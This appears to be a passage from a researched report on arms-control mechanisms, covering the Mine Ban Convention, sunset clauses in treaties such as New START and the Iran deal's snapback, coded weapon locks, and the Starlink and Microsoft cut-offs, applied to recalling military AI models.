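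So far the legal argument has changed little in practice. The campaign found in its 2026 yearbook that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the summary of the previous edition, cites Ukrainian social media posts that suggest companies and individuals in the country are making them. The United States, which never joined the convention, announced a second transfer of mines in December 2024, two weeks after the first. The campaign has published since 1999 and had not conclusively documented a transfer between states before 2024. A recall can bind the army that holds a weapon and still fail if someone outside the agreement supplies more.

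Lebanon, by contrast, joined the convention. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026) announced its accession on 1 May 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) points out that it made the commitment "in the midst of a crisis". That leaves 162 members at the end of 2026, including Ukraine, down from a peak of 166. Russia, which holds an estimated 26.5 million anti-personnel mines, has never joined, nor have China, India, Pakistan or the United States.

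### When the weapon is a file

Like these states, a government that recalled a military AI model would have to rely on its own armed forces to destroy it, but deleted copies would be much harder to count than destroyed mines.

Take the army from the first section, which had its target-recognition model on 400 drones, a contractor's server and the backups of two depots, or 403 copies in all. Suppose that each attempt to delete a copy succeeds 99.9% of the time, and that the failures are independent of each other. The chance that no copy survives is

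0.999^403 ≈ 0.67

so there is about one chance in three that somebody still has the model. A mine-destruction programme that missed one mine in 1,000 would be a success, because a surviving mine is one mine. A surviving file can restore all 400 drones. The 0.2% of mines that members keep for training, measured against the 55 million they have destroyed, would not let them refight a war, but a single copy of a model that an army kept to investigate an accident would be the complete weapon.

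A government that wanted to cheat would also find mines harder to hide than an AI model. A stockpile large enough to matter in a war fills warehouses, and the storekeepers and drivers know it is there, whereas a model fits on a memory stick. An inspector could watch a technician erase the model from a server and still not know whether copies exist elsewhere. This difficulty is related to the practical problem of recalling a model from a drone fleet.

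Negotiators could count hardware instead, since drones and missiles can't be copied like files, but a count wouldn't show whether a drone carries a banned program or a permitted one. The Claymore, a mine that fires fragments in one direction, poses a smaller version of this problem. The convention permits it if a soldier sets it off by remote command and bans it if a tripwire does. An inspector who finds a Claymore in a depot can't tell how the army means to use it, though he can see a tripwire in the field. The equivalent change to a drone is a software update, which he couldn't see by looking at it.

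A state that leaves the convention also needs time to rebuild its arsenal. A South Korean artillery-scattered anti-personnel mine was in exploratory development in 2025 and is due for mass production in 2030 or 2031. Older and simpler designs would take less time, but a state with no stockpile and no production line cannot lay a minefield on the day it leaves. Its neighbours have the six months' notice and some further months to respond. By contrast, a state that had kept one copy of a banned AI model, and still had the drones, could load it within hours of the notice period ending.

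## Arms-control agreements with an end date

The Mine Ban Convention has no end date, so the five states that left it had to give formal notice. Many other arms-control agreements expire automatically. Their sunset clauses end a restriction rather than a permission like the café's permit in the first section, so if nobody acts, governments are free to use the weapon again.

### Restrictions and permissions

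The effect of an end date depends on whether the measure bans a weapon or authorises it. Suppose a group of states agrees to a five-year ban on drones that select human targets, ending on 31 December. In another country, where no ban applies, the defence ministry authorises such a drone for the same five years. If an election or a war distracts everyone and the date passes without a decision, the states that had the ban may use the drones from 1 January, while the other country may no longer use its own.

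| | What ends | If nobody acts | Who has to do the persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset on a restriction | A ban or a limit | The weapon is free | Those who want to keep the limit |
| Sunset on an authorisation | A permission | The weapon must stop | Those who want to keep the weapon |

"A five-year sunset clause for autonomous weapons" could mean that a restriction on the weapons expires after five years, or that an authorisation for them does. Extending a restriction requires the consent of every rival it binds, so one unwilling government can let it lapse. Renewing an authorisation may only require an official in one ministry to sign a form, so the danger is that it will be renewed out of habit.

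### The balloon ban of 1899

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed topics for a peace conference at The Hague, including a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but people speculated a great deal about aircraft in future wars, according to the historical introduction in *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

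Delegates to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference first leaned towards a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. William Crozier, a captain in the American delegation, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He accepted a temporary ban because nobody could yet steer a balloon, so its bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a steerable aircraft might one day strike accurately at the decisive point of a battle, which could shorten wars and save lives, and he did not want to ban such a weapon permanently before anyone had built it.

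The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", so the ban would have applied to aeroplanes. It bound the parties only in wars with each other. The Dutch Treaty Database, Verdragenbank, records that the ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended exactly five years later. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903, so the ban lapsed just as the technology Crozier had in mind was arriving. More than four years passed before a new ban took effect.

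Governments agreed on that new ban at the second Hague conference, in October 1907. By then, progress in flight had made the great powers more reserved about it. The ban was to last "to the close of the Third Peace Conference", according to the UK government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). Fandom's *Hague Convention of 1907*, an entry in a military-history wiki, says that conference was planned for 1914, then moved to 1915. Because the conference never met, the end date never arrived, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* still lists the declaration as in force.

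The international ban on dropping explosives from balloons has had little effect because most of the leading air powers did not join it. The UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* lists Britain and the United States, but not Germany, France, Russia, Italy or Japan. Italy and Germany were therefore not bound by the ban when an Italian airman dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in November 1911 and German airships began bombing British towns in January 1915.

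Crozier had good reason to want a review, because nobody in 1899 could know how accurate bombing would become. But a temporary ban doesn't guarantee a review, since it lapses whether or not anyone has shown that the weapon has improved. If governments had instead authorised aerial bombing for five years at a time, its supporters would have had to present evidence of its accuracy at each renewal.

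### New START

New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for a term of ten years. The two governments could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Keeping the limits in force any longer would have required a new agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check this. The two governments also exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles or bombers, and promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to watch the other.

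Most of this checking had stopped well before the end date. Inspectors made no visits after March 2020, at first because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. Both governments said they would still respect the limits. The expiry in 2026 therefore ended the limits themselves, the promise about satellites, and each side's legal right to demand that inspections resume.

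Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits after it ended. President Trump declined, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). That editorial, from a group that campaigns for arms control, puts most of the blame on Trump. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reports the same offer and refusal. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's unnamed source said that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

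In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would need lengthy work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. By December no negotiations on new limits had begun.

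Washington had reason to want different terms, since a treaty with Russia alone does not limit China. In principle, an end date gives a government a chance to ask for new terms. But the old limits expired before anyone had begun to negotiate new ones, and neither government had to announce that it was leaving, unlike Finland and Poland when they left the mine ban.

### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

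In July 2015 Iran agreed with six governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal six days later. The limits mainly concern enrichment, in which machines called centrifuges raise the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

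The deal has no single end date. The full text, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, sets a separate term for each measure:

| Measure | Term |
|---|---|
| Sales of tanks, warplanes and other heavy arms to Iran need the Council's approval | 5 years |
| The Council calls on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and controls sales of missile technology | 8 years |
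| Iran installs at most 5,060 older centrifuges at its Natanz plant | 10 years |
| Iran enriches uranium to no more than 3.67% and keeps no more than 300 kg of it | 15 years |
| Inspectors keep centrifuge rotors under surveillance | 20 years |
| Inspectors monitor the output of uranium ore plants | 25 years |
| Iran never seeks nuclear weapons | No end date |

Inspections would have outlasted the limits on enrichment. In year 16 Iran could have enriched more uranium, but inspectors would still have been monitoring its centrifuge rotors and uranium ore, so other governments would probably have had some warning if it moved towards a bomb.

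According to the preface, the limits were temporary because Iran expected them to give way to a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial nuclear programme, and the other governments expected to gain confidence in its intentions over the same years. Several restrictions on trade and missiles would lapse on a set date, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

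Resolution 2231 had its own ten-year term, ending on 18 October 2025. The UN Security Council would then permanently end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue, unless a state had first used the resolution's snapback procedure.

### How snapback works

Snapback restores suspended sanctions unless a new decision keeps them suspended. The text published by the UN (2015) sets out the steps:

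1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council must vote within those 30 days on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The sanctions stay lifted if the Council adopts the resolution, or if the government that complained reports in time that the problem has been solved.
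4. Otherwise, at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

The important feature is the question on which the Council votes. A resolution needs at least nine yes votes from the 15 members, and no veto from the five permanent ones: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. If Y is the number of yes votes and V the number of vetoes,

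the Council adopts the resolution if Y ≥ 9 and V = 0

Normally the Council votes on whether to impose sanctions, and Russia can block them with a veto. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so Russia, which wants them lifted, can't use its veto to stop their return. France could restore worldwide sanctions on its own by filing a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. In a reversed vote like this, members vote on whether an arrangement should continue, and it ends if the vote fails.

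Under another paragraph of the same resolution, a deadlock favoured Iran instead. When the deal's joint commission recommended a nuclear sale to Iran, the sale counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it within five working days. Russia could have protected the sale by vetoing that resolution. Drafters can therefore choose which side benefits from a deadlock by how they word the question put to a vote.

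The negotiators were wary of what they had made. The resolution provides that the deal sets no precedent for any other state.

### The complaint of August 2025

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. In 2020 the American government still tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions, and argued in a letter circulated by the UN (2020) that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so. Most of the Council's members thought that a country that had left the deal could no longer complain under it, and the Council's president took no action.

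Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, complained on 28 August 2025. They wrote in their letter that Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). (The deal's limit is 300 kg of a uranium compound, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.) The stock included several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%, which nobody outside Iran had been able to account for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

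The end date forced the three governments to hurry. Snapback took 30 days and would expire with the resolution on 18 October, so they could not have started it much later than mid-September. They offered Iran a temporary extension if it let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not take up the offer.

In a joint letter of 2 September, China, Iran and Russia called the complaint "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept national sanctions they should have lifted, and had not first exhausted the deal's dispute procedures. The Europeans replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is a serious breach. The Europeans have the better case on the wording, since nothing in the relevant paragraphs makes the right to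 complain depend on the complainant's own conduct. The fairness objection is stronger, because the United States broke with the deal first. China's delegate said that this had "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September (UN, *Non-Proliferation*, 2025). Four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. According to the UN meeting record, Iran's delegate insisted that the resolution's timelines were "binding commitments", meaning that the file had to close in October. A week later, the UN recorded the same result, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, on a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months.

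Both resolutions fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so neither failed because of a veto. The reversed question still mattered, because in an ordinary vote on whether to impose sanctions, the Europeans would have had their nine votes but Russia could have vetoed the result. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. According to a summary by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, they included an arms embargo, a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, and bans on enrichment and missile tests.

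### Sanctions without a monitor

After the second vote, Russia's delegate said that no snapback had taken place or ever would (RFE/RL, 2025). In the same report, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at FDD, said he would judge the success of snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that used to investigate breaches.

The old sanctions resolutions provide for a committee of Council members, supported by a panel of independent experts. The committee works by consensus, so two members who deny that it exists can block its decisions. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia rejected the candidates for the panel in April 2026 and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. The Council also could not agree on a chair for the committee. The dispute held up the Council's other committees too. In August,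 Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that members had still not agreed on those committees' leaders for the year.

The Western members could win procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed. In March and again in June, the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold meetings on Iran, according to Security Council Report and a UN record of the June session, but these meetings were no substitute for cargo inspections.

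The panel's mandate also had an end date. The committee has no fixed term, but the experts' mandate had to be renewed by a vote, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The drafters in 2015 had protected the sanctions from a veto, but renewing the panel that monitored compliance took an ordinary vote, which could be vetoed. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that on 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the mandate, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The panel had already been without members all year.

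Two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, Massoud reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Governments that accept snapback can still enforce the sanctions themselves. The European Union reinstated its own measures, which bind European banks and companies, on 29 September 2025. Governments that reject snapback act as if the UN sanctions had not returned. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, cites an American ambassador's allegation that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored embargo. No UN panel exists to investigate the allegation. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on Iran, and the war that followed makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the UN sanctions.

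### Whether end dates help

The main argument for an end date is that governments will sign a temporary limit when they would refuse a permanent one. Crozier accepted a ban on bombing from the air because it would lapse, and Iran accepted limits on enrichment that it regarded as a step towards a normal nuclear industry. An end date also lets the parties correct terms that no longer fit. Several figures in the Iran deal refer to particular models of centrifuge, and a permanent rule based on those models would have become outdated. A permanent treaty that defined autonomous weapons by the software of 2026 would have the same problem.

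Critics reply that a party can simply wait. Suppose that respecting a limit costs a government c a year, and that breaking it openly would cost P in sanctions and retaliation. With T years left, the government does better to wait if

c × T < P

If a government loses 2 units (c) for each year it complies with a limit and 10 units (P) if it breaks the limit, it will tend to break one that has eight years to run and wait out one that has three. Towards the end, the government gives up little by complying, so its compliance may be weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. It can use the last years to prepare, and its rivals have less and less to bargain with.

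The three agreements give only limited support to this criticism. The balloon ban fits it best, because the great powers' interest in bombing grew while the ban was in force. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, when the 15-year ones had more than a decade left. By then American sanctions had returned, so Iran had less to lose (in the formula, P had fallen). Russia suspended New START three years before it was due to end, then offered to keep to the treaty's limits. The end dates in the Iran deal did harm in a different way. They had helped to secure agreement, but they also gave the deal's opponents an argument against it. Trump cited them among his reasons for leaving the deal in 2018, two years before the earliest of them arrived.

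States can leave permanent agreements too, as the departures from the Mine Ban Convention show. But they have to withdraw publicly, whereas an agreement with an end date can lapse without anyone acting.

### A reversed vote for a weapon's authorisation

A government could apply the idea behind snapback to its own weapons. The hypothetical scheme below uses the army from the first section, which has a target-recognition model on 400 drones and an authorisation that ends on 30 June. Some American approvals for military software also have an end date. The reversed vote would deal with problems that appear before the authorisation ends.

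1. Any of three named offices may complain that the model has fallen below a published standard, for example 95% of vehicles correctly identified. They are the testing agency, the armed forces' legal adviser and the accident investigator.
2. The complaint starts a 30-day clock.
3. Within that time a parliamentary committee of nine votes on a motion to keep the authorisation, which needs five yes votes.
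4. If the motion fails, or the committee does not vote, the authorisation ends at midnight after the thirtieth day and the army must remove the model.

If four members want to keep the model, four want it gone and one abstains, an ordinary motion to end the authorisation fails and the drones keep flying. With the motion reversed, so that members vote on whether to continue the authorisation, the same split stops the drones. If the enemy changed the appearance of its vehicles in February, an immediate complaint from the testing agency would make the army defend the model in March instead of in the summer.

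The Iranian case shows where such a scheme could fail. Governments argued for years about who was entitled to complain, so the rule should name the offices that have this right and state that nothing they do forfeits it. A test score leaves less room for dispute than the phrase "significant non-performance" did. The inspectors who confirm that the army has removed the model would need a mandate and a budget that do not depend on an ordinary vote, or the model's supporters could block them as Russia and China blocked the panel.

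Letting an authorisation lapse can also harm the country that does it. Governments that used snapback were restoring sanctions on another country, but a committee that lets an authorisation lapse takes a weapon from its own soldiers, possibly in the middle of a war, while the enemy keeps its drones. One overcautious office could ground 400 aircraft because of a flawed test. In wartime most committees would probably vote to keep the weapon. The main benefit of requiring a vote would then be that the weapon's supporters had to approve it on the record, with the test results in front of them.

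If they lost, technicians would still have to reach the drones, and some of those might by then belong to an ally.

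## Switching off what has been handed to others: Stinger missiles, Starlink and Microsoft

A government can ask an ally or a rebel group to return a weapon, but its holders may want to keep it. In the 1980s, the United States gave Afghan fighters Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat, and almost twenty years later it was still trying to get the leftover missiles back. By contrast, in 2025 and 2026, two American companies cut off military users of their services within days by changing settings on systems the companies ran.

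### Buying back the Stingers

The CIA supplied Stingers to Afghan fighters for use against Soviet aircraft. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a paper from a Geneva research group, puts the number at several hundred. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001), an item on a military news site, reports that about 1,000 were supplied in 1986 and 1987 and that some 500 were left when the Soviet army withdrew in 1989. A Stinger and its launcher weigh about 16 kilograms, and one person can fire it at an airliner as easily as at a helicopter gunship. Because the fighters needed nothing more from the CIA to fire the missiles, Washington had little except money to offer for their return.

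Accounts of the price paid per missile differ. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history site, describes a $55 million programme in 1990 to buy about 300 missiles, or some $183,000 each. *26 Stingers retrieved, 200 still missing*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, cites someone involved in later deals who put the price in the early 1990s at $65,000, including the middleman's commission. These figures could both be right, since a programme's budget covers more than the payments to sellers. Small Arms Survey mentions rewards of $100,000 or more.

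The results are no clearer. Small Arms Survey, relying on a 2001 article, reports that the United States recovered only a few dozen missiles, while Rare Historical Photos claims that it collected most of them. Small Arms Survey is the better source, but its figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Dawn's informant said after the September 2001 attacks that more than 200 Stingers were still missing. If 500 remained in 1989, the fighters must have returned, fired, sold or lost almost 300 by then, and a few dozen returns would explain only a small part of that.

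By then the going rate was $120,000 per missile, 85% more than in the early 1990s, and the new round of purchases had brought in 26. According to StrategyPage, the buy-back mainly raised the black-market price. That seems plausible, because every missile the CIA bought made the others scarcer, and a warlord who expected a better offer next year had a reason to wait.

Many people hoped that the remaining Stingers would stop working as they aged. A Stinger needs a battery unit that powers it for 45 seconds and also holds the coolant for its heat sensor. StrategyPage (2002) explains that ordinary batteries can't replace a dead unit, because without the coolant the missile can't find its target. But it also cites reports that the CIA put new batteries into missiles it had bought back and that some of them worked. Small Arms Survey adds that batteries like the Stinger's can stay usable in storage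 for decades, and that militants have got other old shoulder-fired missiles working with improvised power supplies.

So ageing probably disabled many of the Stingers, but not on a set date. An analyst told RFE/RL that he doubted even the CIA knew how many were still in service. According to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*, the Afghan intelligence service offered to buy them whether they worked or not. The Stinger's makers, unlike those of self-deactivating mines, wanted a weapon that would still fire after years in storage.

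### Timers and location locks

In 2011 rebels looted Libya's shoulder-fired missiles, the largest stock in any country that didn't make its own. The following year Anthony Cordesman, an analyst at a Washington think tank, proposed that manufacturers fit such missiles with two chips. One would disable the missile if it was in the wrong area. The other would act as a sunset clause, disabling the missile at a set time unless someone entered a code to extend its life.

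Governments had already agreed to something similar in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls. One clause calls for launch controls in "newly designed" missiles as the technology becomes available. The controls should not make the missile less effective for its lawful user. These conditions exempt every existing design and give any manufacturer that doubts the technology a reason to wait. In 2015, Small Arms Survey knew of no missile with a secure lock.

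Speed is part of the difficulty. A Stinger operator trains to switch on, track and fire within ten seconds. A satellite-navigation receiver that starts cold needs about 15 minutes to find its position, twenty times as long as the battery lasts. Keeping the receiver on standby would require another battery, which would need regular checks, in a weapon designed to sit in storage untouched for years. A lock that checks only the time is easier, because a receiver can read the time from a satellite signal almost instantly and compare it with a stored expiry date.

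Small Arms Survey compares several places where a manufacturer could put the lock:

| Part of the weapon | How the lock would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Battery unit | The coolant or a component fails after one to five years | Users can connect another power source |
| Gripstock, the reusable handle with the trigger | Without a valid code, it sends the missile faulty guidance | It needs a clock, and thieves may get the code along with the weapon |
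| Friend-or-foe unit, which recognises friendly aircraft | It already receives new codes every few days, and could receive permission to fire with them | The missile fires without this unit today, so the gripstock needs a redesign |
| Missile | A chip disrupts the guidance signals | There is little room, and changes to the missile require expensive tests |

A lock that only sends the missile a yes or no is fairly weak, because a competent technician can send the yes himself. The paper therefore suggests withholding information the missile needs to fly, such as the data its computer uses to move the fins. Without that data, the missile can't steer even if a thief removes the lock.

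Most objections to locks concern who holds the codes more than the electronics. Suppose Poland sells missiles that need a new code every year. If Poland keeps the equipment that issues the codes, it can veto its customer's air defence. If the customer gets the equipment too, thieves or a mutinous general may take it together with the missiles. The customer also suffers if a lock fails when an aircraft attacks, whereas most of the benefit goes to airline passengers in other countries, so it is not surprising that buyers did not ask for locks.

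Poland has sold missiles with a lock. The Polish government confirmed to arms-trafficking investigators that its Grom missiles have individual starting codes, according to TWZ's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*. Georgia bought a batch in 2007 and lost some in its war with Russia the next year. Two launch tubes and a gripstock from that batch turned up in eastern Ukraine after a battle against Russian-backed forces in 2014 or 2015.

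One of the tubes had a battery unit attached and no missile, as if someone had fired it. TWZ suggests this may mean the lock is easy to bypass. But a Georgian crew could have fired the missile in 2008 with the proper code, so the tube is weak evidence of a bypass. Matt Schroeder, who studies these missiles at Small Arms Survey, told TWZ that a lock that works as intended is "a last layer of defense" after export controls and guarded depots have failed. But a starting code does not expire, and if it leaks, anyone with both the code and the missile can fire it.

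SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, has argued for launch controls on the grounds that governments have been a major source, perhaps the largest, of the missiles that armed groups hold. Better security at depots would not stop armed groups from getting missiles that governments give them deliberately.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest thing in service to a lock of this kind is the permissive action link on American nuclear weapons, which prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters a prescribed code. Small Arms Survey describes the simplest version as two tamper-proof boxes, each useless without the other. One is buried in the weapon and can decode a stream of data. The other holds the encoded data the weapon needs and releases it only on receiving the right key.

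The bomb is therefore off by default. If the president has not given the order, or a thief has stolen the bomb, no code arrives and it stays off. The soldiers who guard it can move and service it, but they can't set it off.

Nuclear planners want a weapon to work whenever the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. A coded lock makes unauthorized use less likely, but it also makes the weapon less certain to work when ordered. A commander who worries most about readiness will point out that an enemy could disable the missiles by destroying the headquarters that holds the codes. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. But a single explosion set off by a rogue officer could destroy a city and start a war, and no gain in readiness is likely to outweigh that.

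Giving the codes to more people eases one worry and aggravates the other. Suppose that each holder of the codes has a 90% chance of being reachable in a war and a 0.1% chance of misusing them, independently of the rest. With n holders,

chance that at least one is reachable = 1 − 0.1^n

chance that at least one misuses the codes = 1 − 0.999^n

With one holder, the chances are 90% and 0.1%. With three, they are 99.9% and about 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but adding holders always raises both chances, so a government has to decide how much extra risk of misuse to accept for a more dependable weapon.

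Small Arms Survey knows of no case in which an unauthorised person has detonated a nuclear weapon, though guards and fences are part of the reason. Coded locks suit nuclear weapons partly because the crew has to wait for an order anyway, and the order can include the code. A Stinger crew that sees a helicopter come over a ridge decides for itself whether to fire. Military AI includes systems of both kinds. Technicians who spend an hour preparing a reconnaissance drone have enough time to load a code, but an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles has even less time to react than a Stinger crew.

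### Russia's unregistered Starlink terminals

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Its terminals, which are small flat dishes, are useless without the satellites, and SpaceX can choose which terminals the satellites serve. Ukraine has relied on the service since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes how Russian troops in occupied Ukraine obtained terminals through third countries and front men. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX's software blocked the terminals inside Russia, but that they worked near the Ukrainian border. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 a Russian drone unit began mounting terminals on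 cheap aircraft to hunt targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines.

SpaceX could not just switch off the service along the front, because the Ukrainians were using it there too, as The Washington Times (2026) pointed out. It needed to know which terminals belonged to whom. The pressure to find out increased on 27 January 2026, when a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, sets out what followed:

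- By 31 January, terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h lost their signal.
- On 2 February Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a "whitelist". Ukrainian soldiers would register their terminals through the army's battlefield software and civilians would do so at public service centres. Every other terminal in the country would lose its connection.

On 5 February Fedorov announced that the listed terminals were working and that SpaceX had blocked the Russian ones. Terminals near the front had previously worked unless SpaceX had a reason to block them. Now they were disabled by default, like nuclear weapons with coded locks, and worked only if someone had registered them.

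Some Ukrainian troops also lost their connections. Many units used terminals that soldiers or volunteers had bought privately. According to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*, Fedorov admitted problems for those who had not submitted their lists in time. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян* (roughly, "Whitelisted Starlinks work, while the Russians' terminals are blocked") reports that officials updated the list only once a day at first, so a unit that missed an update could be without its main link for a day. None of these reports gives the number of mistaken cut-offs.

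The effect on the Russians was quick. CEPA, another American think tank, quotes a Russian soldier who complained that "in a single night we completely descended into the Stone Age". Fedorov claimed that Russian command had collapsed. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in the Ukrainian General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas. Euromaidan Press says Ukrainian forces regained 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, although Ukrainian officials did not comment.

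The cut-off did not cause all of that. Wilk and Żochowski (2026), in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, describe a Ukrainian attack in the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February, and note that Ukrainian sources disagreed about how far it got. Most claims about the damage to Russian command also come from Ukraine, which had an interest in making it sound severe. Still, the Russian complaints are consistent with those claims. A month later The Moscow Times (2026) quoted a source who said the army could no longer use Starlink to aim its medium- and long-range attack drones, while Russian officials played the matter down.

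The Russians had trouble finding a substitute for Starlink. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian forces’ Starlink alternative fails* (2026) cites a mid-February claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that the alternatives did not work. The Insider expected the Russian army to go back to laying cable and telephone lines. The whitelist was still in use at the end of November 2026, when 24 Канал's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (roughly, "Ukraine simplifies Starlink registration with a new KFV number") reported that Ukraine had made it easier to add a terminal.

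### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The second cut-off concerned data and software. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out storage and computing on the company's own machines. In May 2025, after months of complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it does not know what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds.

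On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

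Microsoft did not listen to any recordings, because it had promised its customers not to open their files. The investigators instead examined the company's accounts, internal documents and messages, which showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the company for never examining the data. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but other governments on Azure would be alarmed if an investigator could read a customer's intelligence files at will.

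The unit had probably moved most of the data by the time of the decision. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's follow-up report, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Its sources said that the unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the affair, also refers to public reports of a move to a competitor. In it, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts.

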